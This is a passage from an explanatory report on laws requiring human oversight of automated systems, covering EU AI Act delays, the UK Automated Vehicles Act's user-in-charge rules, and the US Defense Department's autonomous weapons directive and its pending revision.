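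Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It also moved machinery to a separate set of rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

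The British Act deals most directly with the moral crumple zone. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines the user-in-charge as a person who sits in the vehicle, in a position to control it but not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. That person has immunity, with exceptions, for offences arising from how the vehicle drives. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that the authorised self-driving entity, for example the manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead. A vehicle that needs no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it.

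The immunity roughly matches responsibility to control, since the company designed the driving and the person did none of it. Responsibility is harder to assign during the handover. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that the person become legally responsible again when a request to take over expires, even if they have not taken the wheel. Whether this is fair depends on how long the request lasts, since drivers in one simulator study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

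The rules on permits for automated passenger services have been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The encyclopedia entry *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reports that the government has delayed full operation of the Act from 2026 to late 2027.

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) leaves the most open. It requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. It does not require a human to authorise every attack, although many people, including some officers, have read it that way. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the earlier version did not require this either. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects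 that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

Much of the judgment the policy does require comes before a weapon is used. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator for input. But weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they select objects rather than people as targets. An automatic missile defence system like Patriot seems to qualify. The exemption is understandable because such attacks leave a person little time to decide, but that is also why the design needs especially careful review beforehand.

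A survey by the US Government Accountability Office suggests that the Pentagon's practice falls short of its separate guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials responsible for AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300.

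On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. No revised text had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would involve.
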